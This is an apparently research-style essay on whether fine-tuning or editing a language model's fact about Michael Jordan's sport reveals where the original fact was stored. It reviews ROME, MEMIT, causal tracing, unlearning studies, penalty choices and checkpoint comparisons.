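### Where the predictions coincide

The overlap between sport and number edits looks like the most useful comparison in the table. It would also avoid a weakness in the test of nine facts about Michael Jordan, where interference from other athletes could hide that two facts share neurons. In the smallest edit, the change to each neuron's output weights depends only on its activation for Jordan, so other athletes don't affect it.

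In any MLP, a sport edit and a number edit in the same layer change the same neurons by the same relative amounts, because the formula for ΔB contains φ(k) whatever the new fact is. This would happen even if separate neurons had originally supplied the two facts. If we found the same neurons in both edits, we would therefore learn which neurons were active, but not what they stored.

The same problem affects the comparison between layers. Suppose that training changes only the output weights of the five MLPs, and ignore any effects that pass through later MLPs. The smallest combined change gives layer ℓ the following share of the new answer:

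share of layer ℓ = ‖φₗ(k)‖² ÷ Σₘ ‖φₘ(k)‖²

If one layer's activation vector has twice the magnitude of another's, that layer supplies four times as much of the new answer. A large change in layer 5 could therefore be due simply to large activations in that layer.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of a model's middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, the layer that training changes may be poor evidence of where the fact was stored before. Kowshik and Feucht describe later work that also suggests this, in which researchers changed facts by editing layers other than the ones where causal tracing had located them.

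The difference between input and output weights is also less clear than it looks. Doubling all of a ReLU neuron's input weights (including the bias) and halving its output weights leaves the result unchanged. But the neuron's activation doubles, so a small change to its output weights has twice the effect, while a small change to its input weights has half the effect. In the smallest edit, the output weights' contribution relative to the input weights' becomes 16 times larger. Researchers would at least have to compare each change with the normal size of the weights. For Pythia's GELU neurons, this rescaling preserves the result only approximately.

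These results are special cases of a general rule. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the baseball and basketball scores for Jordan, which states how much each weight affects that difference. For a small change of size s, the smallest adjustment to all the weights is

Δw = sg ÷ ‖g‖²

The baseball neuron's output strongly affects which sport the model names, so its input weights would generally have a large gradient and change a lot, whether the neuron looks up players' codes or amplifies an earlier baseball signal. Researchers could also calculate the gradient before any training, so they would learn something new only from differences between the trained changes and those the gradient predicted.

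The smallest edit, ΔB, is easy to recognise because it is a rank-one matrix, the product of a single column and a single row. Every neuron's output weights therefore change along the same line. ROME always makes rank-one changes to a chosen layer, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer. This method doesn't reveal which layers held the original fact.

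Spill-over to invented names would be a more reliable test. Low spill-over would show that the layers separate names that share a token, and a fall in spill-over from layer 2 to layer 6 would favour a layered hash over neurons that all work directly from the tokens. If training changed mainly input weights, researchers could also check whether the sport and number edits altered different neurons along the same direction, as the attribute-neuron version predicts. Finding the same direction would not be enough on its own, because the vector that enters a layer is the same for both edits. It would be stronger evidence if a few neurons changed far more than their gradients predicted.

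### How the penalty shapes the change

Dearnaley suggested combining L1 and L2 penalties, and the balance between them could decide whether a fact looks localised. Suppose that four neurons have activations of 2, 1, 1 and 1 for Michael Jordan, and that their output weights for baseball have to raise its score by 7. Training can do this in many ways:

| What training minimises | Changes to the four output weights | Total effect |
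|---|---|---|
| L1: the sum of the absolute changes | 3.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 × 3.5 = 7 |
| L2: the sum of the squared changes | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| L∞: the largest single change | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 2.8 + 1.4 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 7 |

The neurons and their activations are the same in every row. The L1 penalty makes the fact look as if it belonged to one neuron, while the L2 penalty spreads it over all four. With a mixture of the two, each neuron's change is proportional to

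max(0, activation − t)

where the threshold t rises with the relative strength of the L1 penalty. If the four neurons' activations were almost equal, tiny differences between runs could decide which neuron the L1 penalty picked. The runs would then disagree about the neuron even if all four had always shared the fact equally.

Protecting the other athletes would make the L1 solution less extreme, but still very sparse. Suppose that the scores change in proportion to the weights, and that training has to fix the two differences between the three sports' scores for each of 1,500 athletes, which makes 3,000 conditions. If these conditions can be met at all, then by a result from linear programming, some L1 solution changes at most 3,000 weights. The five layers have about 262 million weights, so fewer than one in 80,000 would change, even if the original fact depended on all of them.

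Researchers have limited weight changes in other ways. One of the fine-tuning methods that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME uses an L∞ limit, which tends to spread a change evenly. It comes from *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), which trained models on altered facts while limiting how far the weights could move. That paper notes that a very tight limit leaves the old facts mostly intact but prevents the model from learning the new ones. The strength of the limit therefore matters as well as its type, and comparisons between accounts would be fair only if the model learned the new fact equally well each time.

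### Comparisons that would expose the effect of training

The simplest check is to repeat the experiment with different mixtures of L1 and L2 penalties. If the change involves a few neurons under L1 and thousands under L2, the number of neurons depends more on the penalty than on Pythia. A neuron that changes much more than its gradient predicts under every mixture would be better evidence about Pythia.

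Researchers could also teach the model a sport for an invented athlete, such as Tim Jordan. Pythia presumably has no stored sport for him, so the pattern of changes can't show where one was stored. If a real athlete with equally common names produces the same pattern, the experiment probably isn't detecting the original storage. The comparison should allow for differences in activation, because known names already produce larger MLP outputs.

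Another option is to use a network where we know which weights store the facts. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a benchmark called INJ that tests localisation methods against a known answer. For Dearnaley's experiment, the random-feature layer designed by Garcia and colleagues would be a good test case, because the plain version stores all its facts in the output matrix. Researchers could change one fact in it using the same training and penalties. If the input weights also moved substantially, movement of the input weights in Pythia would not show that Pythia stores facts there.

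Finally, some of the change might have little to do with the particular fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained a language model on new facts and then removed the strongest rank-one component from each weight update. This lowered the model's accuracy on the new facts, which suggests that the component carried part of what those facts had in common. The paper therefore compared each edited model with an ordinarily trained model at the point when it first reached the same accuracy on the new facts. In one comparison on real entities, where that accuracy was 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary model recalled 73%.

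That study changed many facts at once, so a single edit might behave differently. But it is a reason to compare edits for many athletes and subtract whatever they share before interpreting the rest. Researchers should also run the same training with no fact altered, to see how much the weights change anyway.

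## Does a weight change show where the old fact was stored?

Nanda objected to Dearnaley's proposal because a model can learn a new answer without losing the old fact. Training could leave "Michael Jordan plays basketball" in place and add a stronger signal for "baseball" in another layer, perhaps with something that cancels "basketball". The changed weights would then show where training stored the new fact, which may not be where the model stored the old one. Nanda thinks the editing method ROME works this way.

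An invented example shows how many options training has. Suppose that layer 3 adds 5 points to basketball's score for Michael Jordan and layer 5 adds nothing. Training has to put baseball 5 points ahead:

| What training does | Layer 3 adds | Layer 5 adds | Basketball total | Baseball total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | basketball 5 | nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Replaces the old fact | baseball 5 | nothing | 0 | 5 |
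| Cancels it in another layer | basketball 5 | basketball −5, baseball 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Drowns it out | basketball 5 | baseball 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Splits the change | basketball 2.5, baseball 2.5 | basketball −2.5, baseball 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

If the neurons in both layers are equally active for Jordan, splitting the change equally between the layers gives the smallest sum of squared changes. An L2 penalty would therefore favour changing layer 5 as much as layer 3, even though layer 5 had nothing to do with the old fact.

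Editing experiments mostly support Nanda's view. Edits work even in layers with no special connection to the fact, and the old answer can remain readable inside the model afterwards. However, edits confined to the lookup layers seem to remove the old fact more thoroughly. None of these experiments used a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

### Edits succeed in almost any layer

ROME and its successor MEMIT, both from 2022, grew out of an attempt to find where models store facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing (the noise-and-restore method) and found the largest average effects in early to middle MLP layers. ROME edits one of those layers, by default layer 6 in GPT-J. MEMIT can change many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. Both methods reliably changed the models' answers, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

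Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this held for individual facts as well as on average. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset in which each fact comes with a false alternative. For every fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers:

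tracing effect = (P restored − P noised) ÷ (P original − P noised)

In one example, noise reduced the probability that the Space Needle is in "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Restoring enough layers to bring it back to 46% would give a tracing effect of about 0.5. The team then used ROME to insert the false alternative at each of nine layers and measured how far its probability rose towards 100%:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

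ROME did not work best in the layers where tracing located the facts, though it should have if it overwrote stored facts. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less decisive than they look. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer except the last, and when nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation for tracing to explain. The high scores are better evidence for Nanda's objection than the low correlation is. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change facts by editing almost any layer.

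Hase and colleagues also looked for a type of edit that would depend on location. They tried erasing the right answer, strengthening it, changing it to the model's output when the subject was noisy, and making the model give the right answer despite the noise. They tested each task with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning that limited how far each weight could move. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its link to the results was strongest when the model had to answer from a noisy subject, which was the task most like tracing itself.

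The result for erasing is the most surprising. An edit can stop a model from giving an answer without changing the weights that hold the fact, because a later layer can suppress what earlier layers still look up. The researchers suggest that many layers could store any given fact, that some of them happen to do so, and that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They did not test this hypothesis.

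Their study doesn't establish where the old facts were stored either. Causal tracing shows which internal vectors carry information about the answer, but an MLP that only amplifies the signal for a sport would also score highly. Pythia's MLPs in layers 8, 11 and 13 may do this.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case where the evidence from editing looked as strong as possible but was still misleading. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which is a general behaviour rather than a stored fact. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each one. Wang and Veitch tried the same kind of edit on 16 different random sets of 16 heads. These edits often had no noticeable effect, so the heads picked with probes seemed to be special.

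However, the added vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head that the probes rated poorly might have been given a bad vector. The researchers therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads by training on pairs of true and false answers. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as training without any restriction on heads, but it often worked just as well at random heads. They then tried 24 randomly chosen single heads and found five that were equally effective on their own, none of which had a high probe accuracy.

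These edits were less confined than "a single head" makes them sound. Wang and Veitch restricted which heads an edit could write through, but the edit's strength could depend on the output of every head in the same layer. A general behaviour may also be controllable from more places in the model than a single fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. The result is still a warning for Dearnaley's design, which allows changes only in MLP layers 2 to 6, because training would probably succeed there whether or not those layers held the old fact. The evidence that they did hold it comes from the earlier work of reducing Pythia to those layers, and a successful edit would add little to that evidence.

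### What remains of the old sport after an edit

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) came closest to the proposed experiment in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They used Google DeepMind's dataset of 1,567 athletes to edit athletes' sports in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport after each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly, which were 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. They edited only the MLPs, although attention heads after layer 2 also affected how readable the sport was, an effect Google DeepMind had not found in Pythia.

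The researchers assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes and trained the models to produce it, along with the other athletes' true sports and ordinary text. In separate runs, they let training change only the lookup MLPs, only the components selected by causal tracing, only a random selection of components, or every component. All versions did about equally well on the prompt used in training. When the researchers asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new sport more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%.

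The team then tried to recover the old sports by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the altered athletes and testing it on the other half. Since one athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, a model that recovers the second half must still have had the information in some form. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of these sports, compared with about 20% for models whose lookup MLPs were edited. If these are plain accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, so it isn't evidence that any old sports survived.

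This is good evidence that edits outside the lookup layers can leave the old fact in place, but weaker evidence that the lookup layers are the only good place to edit. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the results of training every component, all MLPs or random components as "competitive" with those for the lookup MLPs. However, training every component can also change the lookup layers.

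A related test shows the same pattern more fully. The researchers trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player while keeping the other facts. The table shows how often each model still answered "basketball" afterwards. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| What training could change | Usual prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
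| Every component | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Components chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Components chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

The fourth row clearly shows a model that stops giving an answer in one format but can still give it in another. Guessing among four options would produce "basketball" 25% of the time, so the first three rows are all near or below chance. Random components hardly learned the task, so their multiple-choice result is uninformative.

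Guo and colleagues trained new probes on the edited models, using athletes whose sports they had left alone, and then applied the probes to the athletes whose sports they had changed. After edits guided by causal tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport for almost all of the changed athletes, although the model now answered with the new one. This is the situation Nanda described, and it is partly unavoidable, because layers before the first edited weight produce exactly the same vectors as they did before the edit.

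Training that could change every component is a fairer test of what Dearnaley would see. Averaged over the three models, it left the original sport more readable in the early layers than edits to the lookup MLPs did. In Gemma-2-9B, though, the sport was about equally readable after either method. Unrestricted training doesn't always store the new fact where the old one was, and how far it does so seems to depend on the model.

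The team also tested which weights an optimiser picks when it can choose among all of them. Instead of adjusting weights, it learned which ones to set to zero to change CounterFact answers, with an L1 penalty to keep the number small. Of the roughly 6 million weights the unrestricted version removed, about 1.2 million were in the lookup MLPs, 1.2 million in MLPs that help turn the fact into an answer, and 0.4 million in attention heads that do the same. More than half were in neither mechanism. The heads are much smaller than the MLPs, so the share of their weights removed was about 13 times that of the lookup MLPs. If a sparsity penalty had the same effect in Pythia, it could point researchers to the components that read the sport rather than those that look it up.

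Dearnaley's plan avoids that problem by allowing changes only in the lookup layers, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such edits replace much of the old information. But the results don't show that training reused the same neurons. New neurons in layer 4 could cancel the output of old neurons in layer 3, and a probe after layer 7 would detect only the new sport. Knowing the right range of layers is therefore not enough to decide between the single-step and hashing accounts, which differ in what individual neurons do.

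### Where training writes a new fact

Two studies examined weight changes more directly, mostly with facts that the models had never learned before. In those cases there was no old fact to remove, so the changes can show only where training stores new facts.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught OLMo-7B invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then asked about the consequences, such as which language people speak in John Doe's city. To find out which weight changes mattered, they considered the original model with only one component C (an attention head or MLP) updated to its new weights:

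score of C = reward with C's new weights − reward with all the old weights

The reward can be the log probability of the right answer. A component with a high score carries the new fact in a form the rest of the original model can use, while one whose weights moved a lot for some other reason scores near zero. This already improves on recording which weights changed.

For John Doe's city, the high scores were in early to middle MLPs at his name, the region that matters for recall in Pythia. In another test, the model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo, and the researchers then asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. This time the high scores were in late MLPs at the last token of the prompt.

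The order of the steps explains the difference. To get from John Doe to Japanese, the model has to find Tokyo early enough for later layers to look up its language. To get from the temple to the mayor, it has to find Tokyo first, so only later layers can use the new fact. When the researchers trained only the early layers, the model could answer the first kind of question but not the second. Training only the late layers had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that training stores the same fact in many layers, and that each location supports different uses.

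Feng and colleagues calculated their scores with a linear approximation, which can miss cases where two components carry a fact only in combination. The scores also measure answers about consequences, so a component that helps only with the original sentence would not stand out. Neither problem undermines the main finding for Dearnaley's experiment, which is that a model free to change all its weights may write Jordan's new sport in late layers as well as early ones. The reduced version of Pythia allows this only in the early layers.

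Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, identified the token positions where the model uses the changed weights. They trained four models, including Pythia 2.8B, on 1,000 invented film casts, with about ten differently worded examples for each. Then they ran the original model on a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and switched to the trained model's weights only at selected tokens. Unlike ablation, this leaves the information from earlier steps intact.

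Using the trained weights only at the actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered almost all of the trained model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. Sometimes using them at just one of the two positions was enough. The trained weights could add the co-star to the vector at the name for the original model's later layers to extract, or they could retrieve the co-star at the last token from a name vector that the original model had produced.

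The second route was much weaker in Pythia and GPT-2 XL than in Gemma and Llama. Pythia is therefore better suited to an experiment that tests only the name, but results from it may not generalize well to newer models.

In Gemma and Llama, the team traced the last-token route to particular components by comparing two models. One was trained on each pair of actors in both orders, and the other only on the order opposite to the test. Models trained on a relationship in one order generally can't answer questions about it in the other, so the second model had learned the task but not the answers being tested. Replacing its MLPs and attention output matrices at the last token with the first model's nearly restored full performance. Most of the improvement came from the MLPs and output matrices in the last quarter of the layers.

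One of Nief and colleagues' datasets paired real films with the wrong real actors, which they describe as overwriting existing facts. The results were similar to those for invented films. This doesn't establish that new facts go to the same places whether or not the model has an old fact to replace, because an actor has many co-stars and learning a false one needn't remove the others. Changing Michael Jordan's only listed sport would conflict more directly with an old fact. Nief and colleagues also counted an answer as right if it was among the model's top five predictions, so the old co-star could still have ranked above the new one.

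### Planting a fact in known weights

Researchers don't know where Pythia stored Jordan's sport, so they can't tell whether a weight change shows the right location. They could test the method on a fact whose location they chose.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) designed the INJ benchmark, in which they train a piece of new information into a small set of weights and then test whether a localisation method can find those weights. Their released code supports versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, including Pythia 2.8B, so a lot of the preparatory work is already done.

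Researchers could test this by changing only a few neurons in layer 3 of Pythia to teach it that the invented athlete Tim Jordan plays basketball. They would then retrain the model to say "baseball", with all five lookup layers free to change, and measure how much of the weight change was in those neurons. One trial wouldn't be enough, because those neurons might be very active for the name and so change anyway. The researchers should repeat the test on several copies of the model, storing the same fact in different neurons in each. The method can detect where a fact was stored if the change is concentrated in the neurons chosen for each copy, but if the same neurons change every time, it is detecting something else about the model.

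A failure here would be a serious problem for the experiment, but a success would be less conclusive. A planted fact is compact and separate from other facts, while a fact learned in pretraining may involve thousands of neurons that are also used for facts about other athletes.

Chang and colleagues' other benchmark, DEL, deals with naturally memorised text, which has no known location to check against. Instead, they switch off the neurons that a method identifies and measure how much of a memorised passage the model loses. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the two benchmarks broadly agreed on which methods worked well, but that it was hard to erase one passage with any method without harming others. The neurons each method found tended to matter for other memorised text too. We would expect the same difficulty with athletes if they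 share neurons, as they do in both the single-step and bagging accounts.

### Using a network with a known mechanism

Small networks offer a stricter check, because researchers can know the whole mechanism and not just the location of one fact. In the one-layer transformer that *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) analyses, a single matrix W_V does all the memorising. The strength of a fact with subject s and answer a is

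S = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where φ gives the vector for a token. With a subject called Jordan, researchers could calculate S for basketball and baseball before and after an edit. If S for basketball falls to the level of an unrelated answer, training has removed the old fact. If it stays the same while S for baseball rises above it, training has drowned the old fact out. Training could also leave W_V alone and change the attention weights, which control how much Jordan's stored information reaches the output.

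This network has only one place to store a fact, so it can't be used to test Nanda's main worry. A better test would use two MLP layers, with the fact built into one of them. Garcia and colleagues' random-feature memory could serve as the first layer, and the second could start with random input weights and output weights of zero. Any change in the second layer would then be a new fact written in a place that had never held the old one. By varying the penalty and the second layer's activations, researchers could learn when training replaces a fact and when it overrides it.

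Researchers could also build one network that hashes names and another that recognises them in a single step, then apply the same edit to both. If the weight changes looked alike, the experiment could not distinguish the two accounts even under ideal conditions, and there would be little point in running it on Pythia. If the changes looked different, researchers would know what patterns to look for in Pythia, but it might still use a mechanism that matches neither network.

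### Trying to recover the old fact

Relearning can show that an old fact survived an edit. It works best when researchers change many athletes' sports at once, so that they can retrain on some athletes and test the rest. But the test can mislead. When Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining on half of the players restored the correct sport for all the others, whichever components they had edited. The model could learn to say "basketball" again for the whole group. Giving each athlete a randomly chosen wrong sport avoids this shortcut.

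After altering a single fact, such as Michael Jordan's sport, researchers could compare how many training steps the model needs to relearn "basketball" for Jordan with how many it needs to learn a sport for an invented athlete with equally common names. Much faster relearning for Jordan would suggest that something of the old fact remained, although the model might also learn facts about him more easily because his name is familiar.

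Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence than recovering one. In Guo and colleagues' CounterFact tests, relearning restored no more than 7% of the old answers, whichever set of components had been edited, and they concluded that the test was too weak for those facts. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It analyses a small network that stores facts in its MLP and then learns a new question format. Fine-tuning on some facts can make others accessible in that format, but only if the examples cover enough of the ways the original training text expressed the relation. With too few examples, a fact can remain in the weights but be inaccessible in the new format.

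A model can even stop recalling old facts and then recall them again without any retraining on them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* trained OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of older, unrelated facts. Recall collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new facts, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real entities, recall never recovered. So whether an old fact looks erased can depend on when researchers stop training. The same could be true of a fact that training deliberately changes, but the study didn't test that.

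Researchers could also restore the original weights one layer at a time and see when "basketball" returns. The result is easy to misinterpret, because it identifies the layer that training changed, which may not be the layer that stored the fact. In the example at the start of the section, restoring layer 3 brings back "basketball" if training replaced the fact there, and restoring layer 5 brings it back if training made that layer cancel or drown out the fact.

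Removing the changed layer's contribution altogether would be more informative. Suppose that researchers replace its output at the name with an average over many athletes. If training had replaced the old fact, both sports would lose their support. If training had overridden it from another layer, the old answer would come back:

| What training did | Layer whose output researchers average out | Basketball | Baseball |
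|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the fact in layer 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelled it from layer 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Drowned it out from layer 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Split the change | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The totals assume that the average favours neither sport and that the two layers work independently. In Pythia, however, later MLPs use the output of earlier ones, so averaging out layer 3 would also disturb layer 5. The test would be most reliable for the last layers in the lookup, because fewer layers follow them. The test also averages out whole layers, so it would miss an override by other neurons in the same layer unless researchers averaged out only the changed neurons.

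### Going back to when the model learned the fact

All of these tests start with an edit. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, could help locate the original fact without one. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Researchers could look for two neighbouring checkpoints between which the probability of "basketball" for Michael Jordan rises sharply. They could then copy one MLP at a time from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and calculate Feng and colleagues' score. This test would not write a false fact that researchers could confuse with the true one.

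No one appears to have done this kind of study on athletes. It would also be difficult, because the model learns a great deal between two checkpoints and most of the weight changes would be unrelated to Jordan. And a famous athlete's sport might become more probable gradually over many checkpoints, with no clear moment of learning.

Copying a single layer could fail even if that layer held the fact. In a layered hash, the lookup weights in layer 5 fit the codes that layers 2 to 4 produce. If those codes had changed between the checkpoints, the copied layer would receive codes it couldn't use. Copying layers 2 to 5 together might then work even though copying any one of them alone failed. But two layers that each supply part of a single-step vote could produce a similar result. Researchers would have to check whether the votes add up or whether the later layer works only with the earlier one.

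Further training could change where the fact is stored after the model learns it. Researchers could repeat the comparison between later checkpoints and the finished model, but by then the probability of "basketball" may already be close to 100%, leaving little change to trace.
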